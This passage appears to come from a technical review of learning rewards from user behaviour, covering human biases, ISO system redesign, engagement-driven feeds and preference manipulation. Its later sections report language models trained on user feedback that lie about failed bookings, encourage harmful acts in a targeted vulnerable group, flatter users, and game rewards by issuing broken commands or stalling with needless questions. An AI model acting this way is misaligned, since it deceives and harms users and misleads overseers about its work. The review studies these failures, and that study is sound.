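Hong and colleagues then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a clone on these landings to represent human behaviour and gradually mixed it into a model that assumed near-perfect flying. As the assumed model came to resemble the clone, the inferred reward improved steadily. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the models improved because they were given data on how people fly. The test shows that a more accurate model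 helps, but not how to find one for a support chat or how accurate it needs to be. Hong and colleagues also warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that perfectly rational people are often not the easiest to learn from. Suppose a solution is worth either 5 or 20 times the effort of a follow-up to a customer, and a follow-up works half the time. A patient customer, with a discount factor of 0.9, follows up in both cases, so we learn nothing about the solution's value. An impatient customer, with a discount factor of 0.2, values a follow-up at $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 5 = 0.5$ or $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 2$, less the effort of 1. This customer leaves in the first case and follows up in the second,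 so a single action reveals how much the solution is worth.

This helps only if the researcher knows about the customer's impatience. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and sees the customer leave will conclude that a solution is worth less than 2.2 follow-ups, which is wrong in both cases.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They used randomly generated decision processes with 64 possible rewards. When the inference method modelled the departure correctly, seven of the eight kinds made behaviour more informative about the reward than rational behaviour, at least at some strength. The exception was a distortion in how people weigh gains and losses.

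They found the same thing in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the driver had one of four rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, and the method did no better than guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake when their reward strongly favored speed. Watching them gave the method about as much information as ruling out two of the four rewards.

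When the method wrongly treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than the probabilities it started with. The model of a person's bias didn't have to be exact, though. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength, or modelling one kind of short-sightedness as another (such as heavy discounting as a limit on how far ahead someone plans), was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption.

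All of these people were simulated. Checking the inferences for real people would require finding out what they want, and Chan and colleagues point out that this would itself require an assumption about their biases.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the researcher knows the person's reward for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

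The planner was a neural network, because a network could be trained on demonstrations and then used to work backwards from a policy to a reward. The tasks were grid worlds with seven squares of non-zero reward, and the demonstrators were 12 simulated agents, six of which chose with added noise. When some rewards were known, the network was trained on 7,000 tasks and then used to infer the rewards of 1,000 others. When none were known, the network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, and then the planner and the rewards were adjusted together.

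The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner earns when it pursues the inferred reward.

| Method | Average over all 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choices | 67.0% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann-rational choices | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
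| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the demonstrators' biases worked better than assuming they had none, but Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network as the planner lost far more performance than this gained. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, while the learned planners reached between 86% and 89%. However, that conclusion depends on the demonstrator. The exact planner also did well with the biased agents that had no added noise, but it reached only 8.7% with a Boltzmann-rational agent. Its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%, below both learned planners.

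The last row of the table gives the results for the network without the near-optimal start. It predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grid worlds better than any other method. For the optimal demonstrator it was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% when it started near optimal. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. They scored the same 2.6% for every demonstrator, which suggests that they had nothing to do with the demonstrator. The planner had apparently accounted for all of the behaviour by itself. An ordinary training run can thus find one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate solutions, and checking predictions would not have caught it.

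### Comments on YouTube

*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) applies a realistic model of behaviour to data from about 140,000 videos, published on 25,000 channels between 2007 and 2015, with more than nine million users. It treats viewers as rationally inattentive, an idea from economics in which looking closely takes effort, so people choose how closely to look before they act. A viewer who doesn't react to a detail may therefore care about it but not think it worth checking.

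The model treats all viewers in one of YouTube's 18 categories as a single decision-maker. The state $x$ is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action $a$ is the group's response after two days. It combines the number of comments (fewer than 100, or at least 100) with the balance of likes and dislikes (negative, neutral or positive), which gives six possible values. The viewers have a utility $u(x,a)$, which serves as the reward, and a cost of attention. The researchers do not fix the utility or the cost in advance.

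Most IRL methods assume that some reward explains the data. Hoiles and colleagues first test whether one does, using two conditions. The first is that no other response would have suited the viewers better, given what their response reveals about the video:

$$\sum_x p(x \mid a)\,\big[u(x,a) - u(x,b)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all responses } a, b$$

The second concerns attention. For two categories $i$ and $j$, it requires

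$$G_{ii} + G_{jj} \ge G_{ij} + G_{ji}$$

where $G_{ij}$ is the average utility that viewers in category $j$ could get from the information gathered by viewers in category $i$. If swapping would raise the total, at least one group has chosen its attention badly. As printed, both conditions also hold when the utility is the same for everything, so no data could fail them. Some categories did fail, so the program that ran the test must have excluded that solution somehow.

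Of the 153 pairs of categories, 45 passed. Those 45 are all the possible pairs among ten categories, which contain 90% of the videos. When the researchers required the cost of attention to follow the standard formula from information theory, only two categories passed. Hoiles and colleagues argue that the failures were narrow, because relaxing the conditions by an average of 0.12% of the size of the utilities would have let them pass. But the pairs that passed also did so narrowly, by an average of only 0.7%, so the test provides little evidence about which groups were rational.

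They then estimated utilities from 80% of the data, used them to predict responses in the rest, and reported an accuracy of 83%. This means that in 15 of 18 cases (nine categories at two levels of popularity), the utility correctly predicted whether the number of comments would be high or low. The rule that popular videos get many comments and unpopular ones get few was right in 16. The utility predicted the exact response in five cases, which is a third of the 15 and no better than guessing among the three kinds of sentiment.

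The prediction target is also odd. The paper's formula defines it as the response that most reliably indicates a popular video, rather than the most common response to popular videos.

One comparison does favour the attention model. Without the second condition, all 18 categories passed the test, but the average squared error of the predictions rose from 2.45 to 3.85. An assumption that excludes some data can therefore be worth having. However, this error measure is crude because the responses are numbered from 1 to 6, which makes "few comments, positive" and "many comments, negative" neighbours.

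Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. This conclusion depends on treating all the viewers in a category as one decision-maker, even though a popular video has more people who could comment. The paper's data suggest that the typical viewer is less likely to comment on a more popular video. The number of comments is roughly $0.023\,v^{0.88}$, where $v$ is the number of views, so a video with 10,000 views gets about 76 comments, or one for every 130 views, and a video with a million views gets about 4,400, or one for every 230. As with the follow-up box, whether the inferred preference is positive or negative depends on who the model assumes made the choice.

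## Redesigning a system around an inferred reward

An inferred reward that is wrong about people leads to wrong predictions. If a company also uses the reward to decide how its system responds, the error changes what people see, then what they do, and then what the next log contains.

The Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) repeatedly redesigns a system around an inferred reward. *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) presents it for search engines, dialogue systems and other products whose operators control the responses but can't observe whether users benefit from them.

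### Swapping the user and the system

ISO starts with the user as the agent. A state is a response from the system, such as a page of search results, and an action is what the user does next. Most IRL methods take the transition function $T$ as given, but here it is the system's own way of responding, which the operator can rewrite. Li and colleagues define the best system as the one in which an optimal user does best:

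$$T^* = \arg\max_{T}\,\max_{\pi}\, V^{\pi}_{T}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{T}$ is the value of the user's policy $\pi$ when the system responds according to $T$. One round goes as follows:

1. Infer a reward for each state from the recorded sessions, for example with maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Compute the policy that a user with this reward would follow in the current system.
3. Swap the roles, so that the system is the agent. Its state combines the response the user last saw with the action the user took, and its action is the choice of the next response. The user's policy from step 2 becomes the transition function. The reward is still the user's.
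4. Find the best policy for the system by direct reinforcement learning, and use it as the new $T$.
5. Release the new system and let users adapt to it.
6. Record new sessions and start again, until neither the system nor the users change.

Suppose a support customer looks at a bill and asks about a charge. In the swapped problem, the bill and the question together are the assistant's state, and the assistant might choose between explaining the charge and offering a refund. The customer's policy determines what happens next.

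If the reward is right and both computations are exact, a round can't make users worse off. The new system is at least as good for people who carry on as before, and they change their behaviour only to do better still. If the reward is wrong, a round could leave them worse off. Even with the right reward, the process can still stop at a poor result, where each side is playing a best response to the other but they might do better by changing together, as with the voice assistant and its user who both kept to full sentences.

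The method also needs limits on $T$, since otherwise every action would lead straight to the most rewarding state. A travel site, for instance, can't confirm a hotel before the customer has entered payment details. A support assistant is limited further because it can't control whether the answer it chooses solves the problem.

### Forty simulated systems

Li and colleagues tested ISO on 40 randomly generated systems, each with 64 states and four actions. A random quarter of the states were worth 1 to the user and the rest were worth 0. Depending on the version, each action could lead to 32, 8 or 2 next states. In every round the method learned from 15,000 simulated sessions of 30 to 40 steps. After about 100 rounds, they measured how much an optimal user with the true reward would get from the final system.

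| Sessions used to infer the reward | 32 next states | 8 next states | 2 next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original system) | 1.50 | 1.98 | 2.92 |
| Scored | 4.21 | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Unscored, all optimal | 2.45 | 4.04 | 3.86 |
| Unscored, 20% adversarial | 2.52 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Unscored, 60% adversarial | 1.92 | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| Unscored, 20% of actions noisy | 2.40 | 4.06 | 3.90 |
| Unscored, 60% of actions noisy | 1.96 | 3.83 | 3.72 |

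(In adversarial sessions, the simulated user favours the actions that an optimal user would avoid.)

The paper reports the rise from 1.50 to 4.21 as an improvement of "281%", but 4.21 is 281% of 1.50, so the improvement is 181%.

The scored sessions included exact totals of the true reward, so regression recovered that reward perfectly. Their row is therefore an upper bound, and only the unscored rows test IRL. The reward inferred from unscored optimal behaviour produced 92% of the gain achieved with scores when there were eight possible next states, but only 35% when there were 32.

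Some of the gain may come from predictability rather than from inferring the right reward. Reinforcement learning tends to make a system's responses more predictable, and an optimal user can steer a predictable system towards good states even if it was designed around a different reward. The starting values fit this explanation, since the systems with only two possible responses to each action began at 2.92 and those with 32 began at 1.50. Predictability might also explain why ISO still helped when 60% of the sessions were adversarial. Redesigning the systems around a random reward would have shown how large this effect is, but the paper reports no such comparison.

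### Why inference got worse as sessions grew alike

In the most connected systems, the inferred reward became less accurate over the rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems*, also reported this. As ISO improved the system, more sessions passed through the same states, so maximum-entropy IRL had less variety to learn from.

Suppose the support assistant offers two links, one to a refund page and one to an explanation of the charge, and 60% of customers choose the refund. Maximum-entropy IRL infers that the refund page is worth $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ more than the explanation. ISO then makes both links lead to the refund page. In the next log, every session contains a refund page whichever link the customer clicked, so the clicks no longer show which page customers prefer, and any weight on the explanation fits equally well.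 The new log contains no evidence that 40% of customers wanted the explanation, so it gives the company no reason to restore it.

The problem is worst with 32 possible next states because the system has the most freedom to send everyone to the same state. With only two, sessions have to stay more varied.

One remedy would be to keep the old logs, along with a record of how the system responded at the time. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under several versions of a system narrows down the reward more than behaviour under one. Another remedy would be to leave a small share of users on a more varied version. Li and colleagues don't report trying either. They suggest better IRL methods, but no method can recover a preference from choices that didn't affect the outcome.

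### The neural test

A second test replaced the tables with neural networks. Each state was a list of 50 numbers, and the user had ten possible actions. The researchers used Fu and colleagues' adversarial method to infer the reward from 20,000 sessions. They ran three rounds on each of five random systems and penalized moving far from the original system, because abrupt changes confuse people.

When the true reward followed a simple formula, users did better after the redesign, even when ISO had to infer both their reward and their policy. The gains were smaller when the true reward was a network with random weights, and in some of those tests the average return fell after the first round. Li and colleagues point out that what real people want is unlikely to be random and that real systems don't start out responding at random. Both points are fair, but real people could still be hard to model.

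Both tests used only simulated users. Within each system, these users all wanted the same things, never changed what they wanted, and adapted fully to every new version. The ISO study is part of Li's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-driven Objectives*, which later applies learned rewards to dialogue. The thesis also returns to supervised learning for task-oriented systems, partly because supervised learning doesn't need a user simulator.

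### Sessions that people regret

ISO assumes that people who keep using a system are getting something they value from it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people for whom this is false. The paper is theoretical and doesn't use IRL, but it applies to any method that infers what people want from their continued use of a system. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a method to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

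In the model, a user looks at one item after another. An item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average by the user's considered judgement, and the time it takes could have been spent on something worth $W$. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the user still wants more. There is also a probability $p$ that an impulse carries the user on to the next item before they can decide to stop. The expected value of a visit and its expected length are

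$$\text{value} = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants and the second covers the ones they look at only on impulse. If the value would be negative, the user never opens the app. With $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$, four possible feeds give these results:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Value to the user |
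|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard to put down | 0.8 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

An operator who sees visits grow from five items to ten can't tell from their length whether the user has gained 5 or lost 5. If the operator keeps making the feed harder to put down, engagement rises until the user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

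More compulsive items may also be more enjoyable, so they are not always worse for the user. If $\bar{v}$ rises by the same amount as $p$, the user does best when $p$ is about 0.55 and a visit lasts about six items. Engagement keeps rising until $p$ is about 0.90, when a visit lasts more than 14 items and is worth nothing to the user.

All of this can happen to a company that cares only about its users' welfare. An IRL method whose behaviour model leaves out impulses would infer from a log of people continuing or leaving that they valued the items they later regretted. Adding impulses to the model would help only if the data can separate $p$ from $q$. The decision to open the app is one source of such data, because in this model only the considered preference controls it, but it shows only that a visit is worth something.

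### What people say they want from a feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies and pauses of at least two minutes. It treated engagement as the objective and never inferred a reward that would explain users' behaviour, so it wasn't IRL.

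In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

People wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political selections less (by 0.18). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. The tweets it chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

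Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility reduced it a great deal, without showing readers more tweets from their own side. With only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to show. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

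*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a later study of young adults, found a wider gap. The news feeds that participants put together for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so shuffling the posts would have matched their stated choices better than maximising engagement. Their feeds did not cut them off from opposing views, which suggests that asking people what they want does not inevitably produce the one-sidedness found in the Twitter study.

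One safeguard is to ask people what they want, though they won't always prefer the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline that ignored the interview 29% of the time. The way one asks also matters, since participants who set out their wishes in a structured manual format were almost evenly split, at 33% and 28%.

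*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead re-ranks people's own Twitter feeds by values they hold. In its experiment, 141 participants judged which of two feeds contained more content reflecting a given value. This tests whether people can recognise the change, which is easier to establish than whether it serves them well.

### Raising the score by changing the user

Asking people what they want is not enough if the system can change what they want. ISO lets users' behaviour adapt but assumes that their reward stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It extends the MDP so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to what the system does. This work is also theoretical and includes no IRL experiment, but it is directly relevant to any system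 built around an inferred reward.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them at first and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0. If the system shows him one theory at each of ten steps and adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$. By Bob's original standards, the same ten steps are worth −1,000.

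Nothing in the log would look wrong. An IRL method fitted to Bob's later sessions would correctly infer that he now likes conspiracy theories, and an operator who refitted the reward every round would see satisfaction rise.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find problems with all of them. Four of the eight show the range:

| Whose reward counts | What can go wrong |
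|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing the person pays off if the system plans far enough ahead |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold the person to wants they would have outgrown |
| The person's at the end | The original wants count for nothing, so changing the person can pay off at once |
| Every reward the person could come to have | The only system that all of them accept may be one that does nothing |

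Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the first row. Within a single round, ISO is closer to the second row, because it infers a reward and holds it fixed during the redesign. Refitting the reward between rounds wouldn't necessarily free Bob if he was already a believer when the process began, since he would keep asking for the same material.

Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix either. Converting Bob isn't worthwhile over one or two steps, but short planning favours clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead can take that loss into account, but it can also find more elaborate ways to influence people.

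An earlier proposal, from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), was to predict how a recommender would shift people's preferences and penalise the shift during training. In simulations, penalised systems kept preferences significantly closer to reference points that the researchers considered safe, such as people's initial preferences. The method requires a model of how users choose, and if that model is wrong, the method could penalise the wrong shifts. The designer must also decide which shifts are safe, because keeping people as they are would be a poor aim for some systems, such as a tutor.

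### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. This is direct reinforcement learning, because the ratings themselves serve as the reward. The experiment is relevant by analogy, since a reward inferred from the same ratings would favour the same answers.

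The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose behavior was almost entirely acceptable before training. The same model simulated the users' ratings in most of the tests, and GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the rest. In one set of conversations, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give a bad rating when they heard about the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another set, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

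Real therapy users wouldn't all reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in this group and treated everyone else properly. The result also held when the descriptions used cues other than the word "gullible".

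Behaviour like this is hard to catch by sampling. A random sample of 100 conversations would miss a 2% group entirely about 13% of the time. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) found no difference between this model and the original.

The published version of ISO would be less prone to this, because it fits one reward to everyone and its states contain no information about the user. Li and colleagues suggest adding users' characteristics to the state so that the method can personalise. That is a sensible way to serve people with different wants, but it would also give the system the information it needs to single people out.

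Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even at 75% of the total, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

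The simulated users were built to be exploitable, so we can't use the study to estimate how common such users are. It does show that an average over users can hide serious harm to a few of them.

### Systems trained on real reactions

Since 2025, several companies have described training models on the reactions of real users. Their accounts are the best available evidence of what happens when a deployed system optimizes a reward based on how people use it, though none describes IRL in the narrow sense, which requires a model of how a person's wants produce their actions.

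In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a chatbot's message a heart. Users give hearts to about one message in 1,000. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

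They then trained the chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and compared three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. A small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, or about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Most visibly, the chatbot became more "positive and bubbly". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

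People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and a model trained too hard on this reward learned to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". As with answer length in PARED, optimisation exaggerated a feature that had only accompanied good answers. Han and colleagues tried removing examples in which users' reactions conflicted with safety, but this barely reduced the reward model's bias against proper refusals. They instead relied on the separate safety reward and gave hearts a small weight. That reduced the damage in their tests, but it works only for faults that another reward can measure.

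OpenAI had no such measure for sycophancy in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. It began withdrawing the update within days.

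The trial measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it couldn't serve as an independent check on a reward made from ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a release and will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement it published the same week. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but by Carroll and colleagues' argument, it could also reward an assistant for making people dependent on it.

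Evidence from another assistant suggests that the problem goes beyond one faulty update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the assistant might disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe signs a thumbs-up more often than average. According to the paper, this may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, in which case the ratings would be accurate and the hard question would be whether to honour them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

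Reactions seem to be a better guide when they are closely tied to the task. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the model had as many opportunities to make suggestions as before, programmers accepted about the same number.

The company now uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing a version to users, turning their responses into rewards and training the next version on them. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, this cycle can repeat every five hours, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

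Composer still learned to raise its score without doing better work. It issued broken commands, which avoided a negative reward, and put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. When a programmer keeps an edit, that is good evidence the edit was useful, but a model that makes no edit also avoids the penalty for a bad one.
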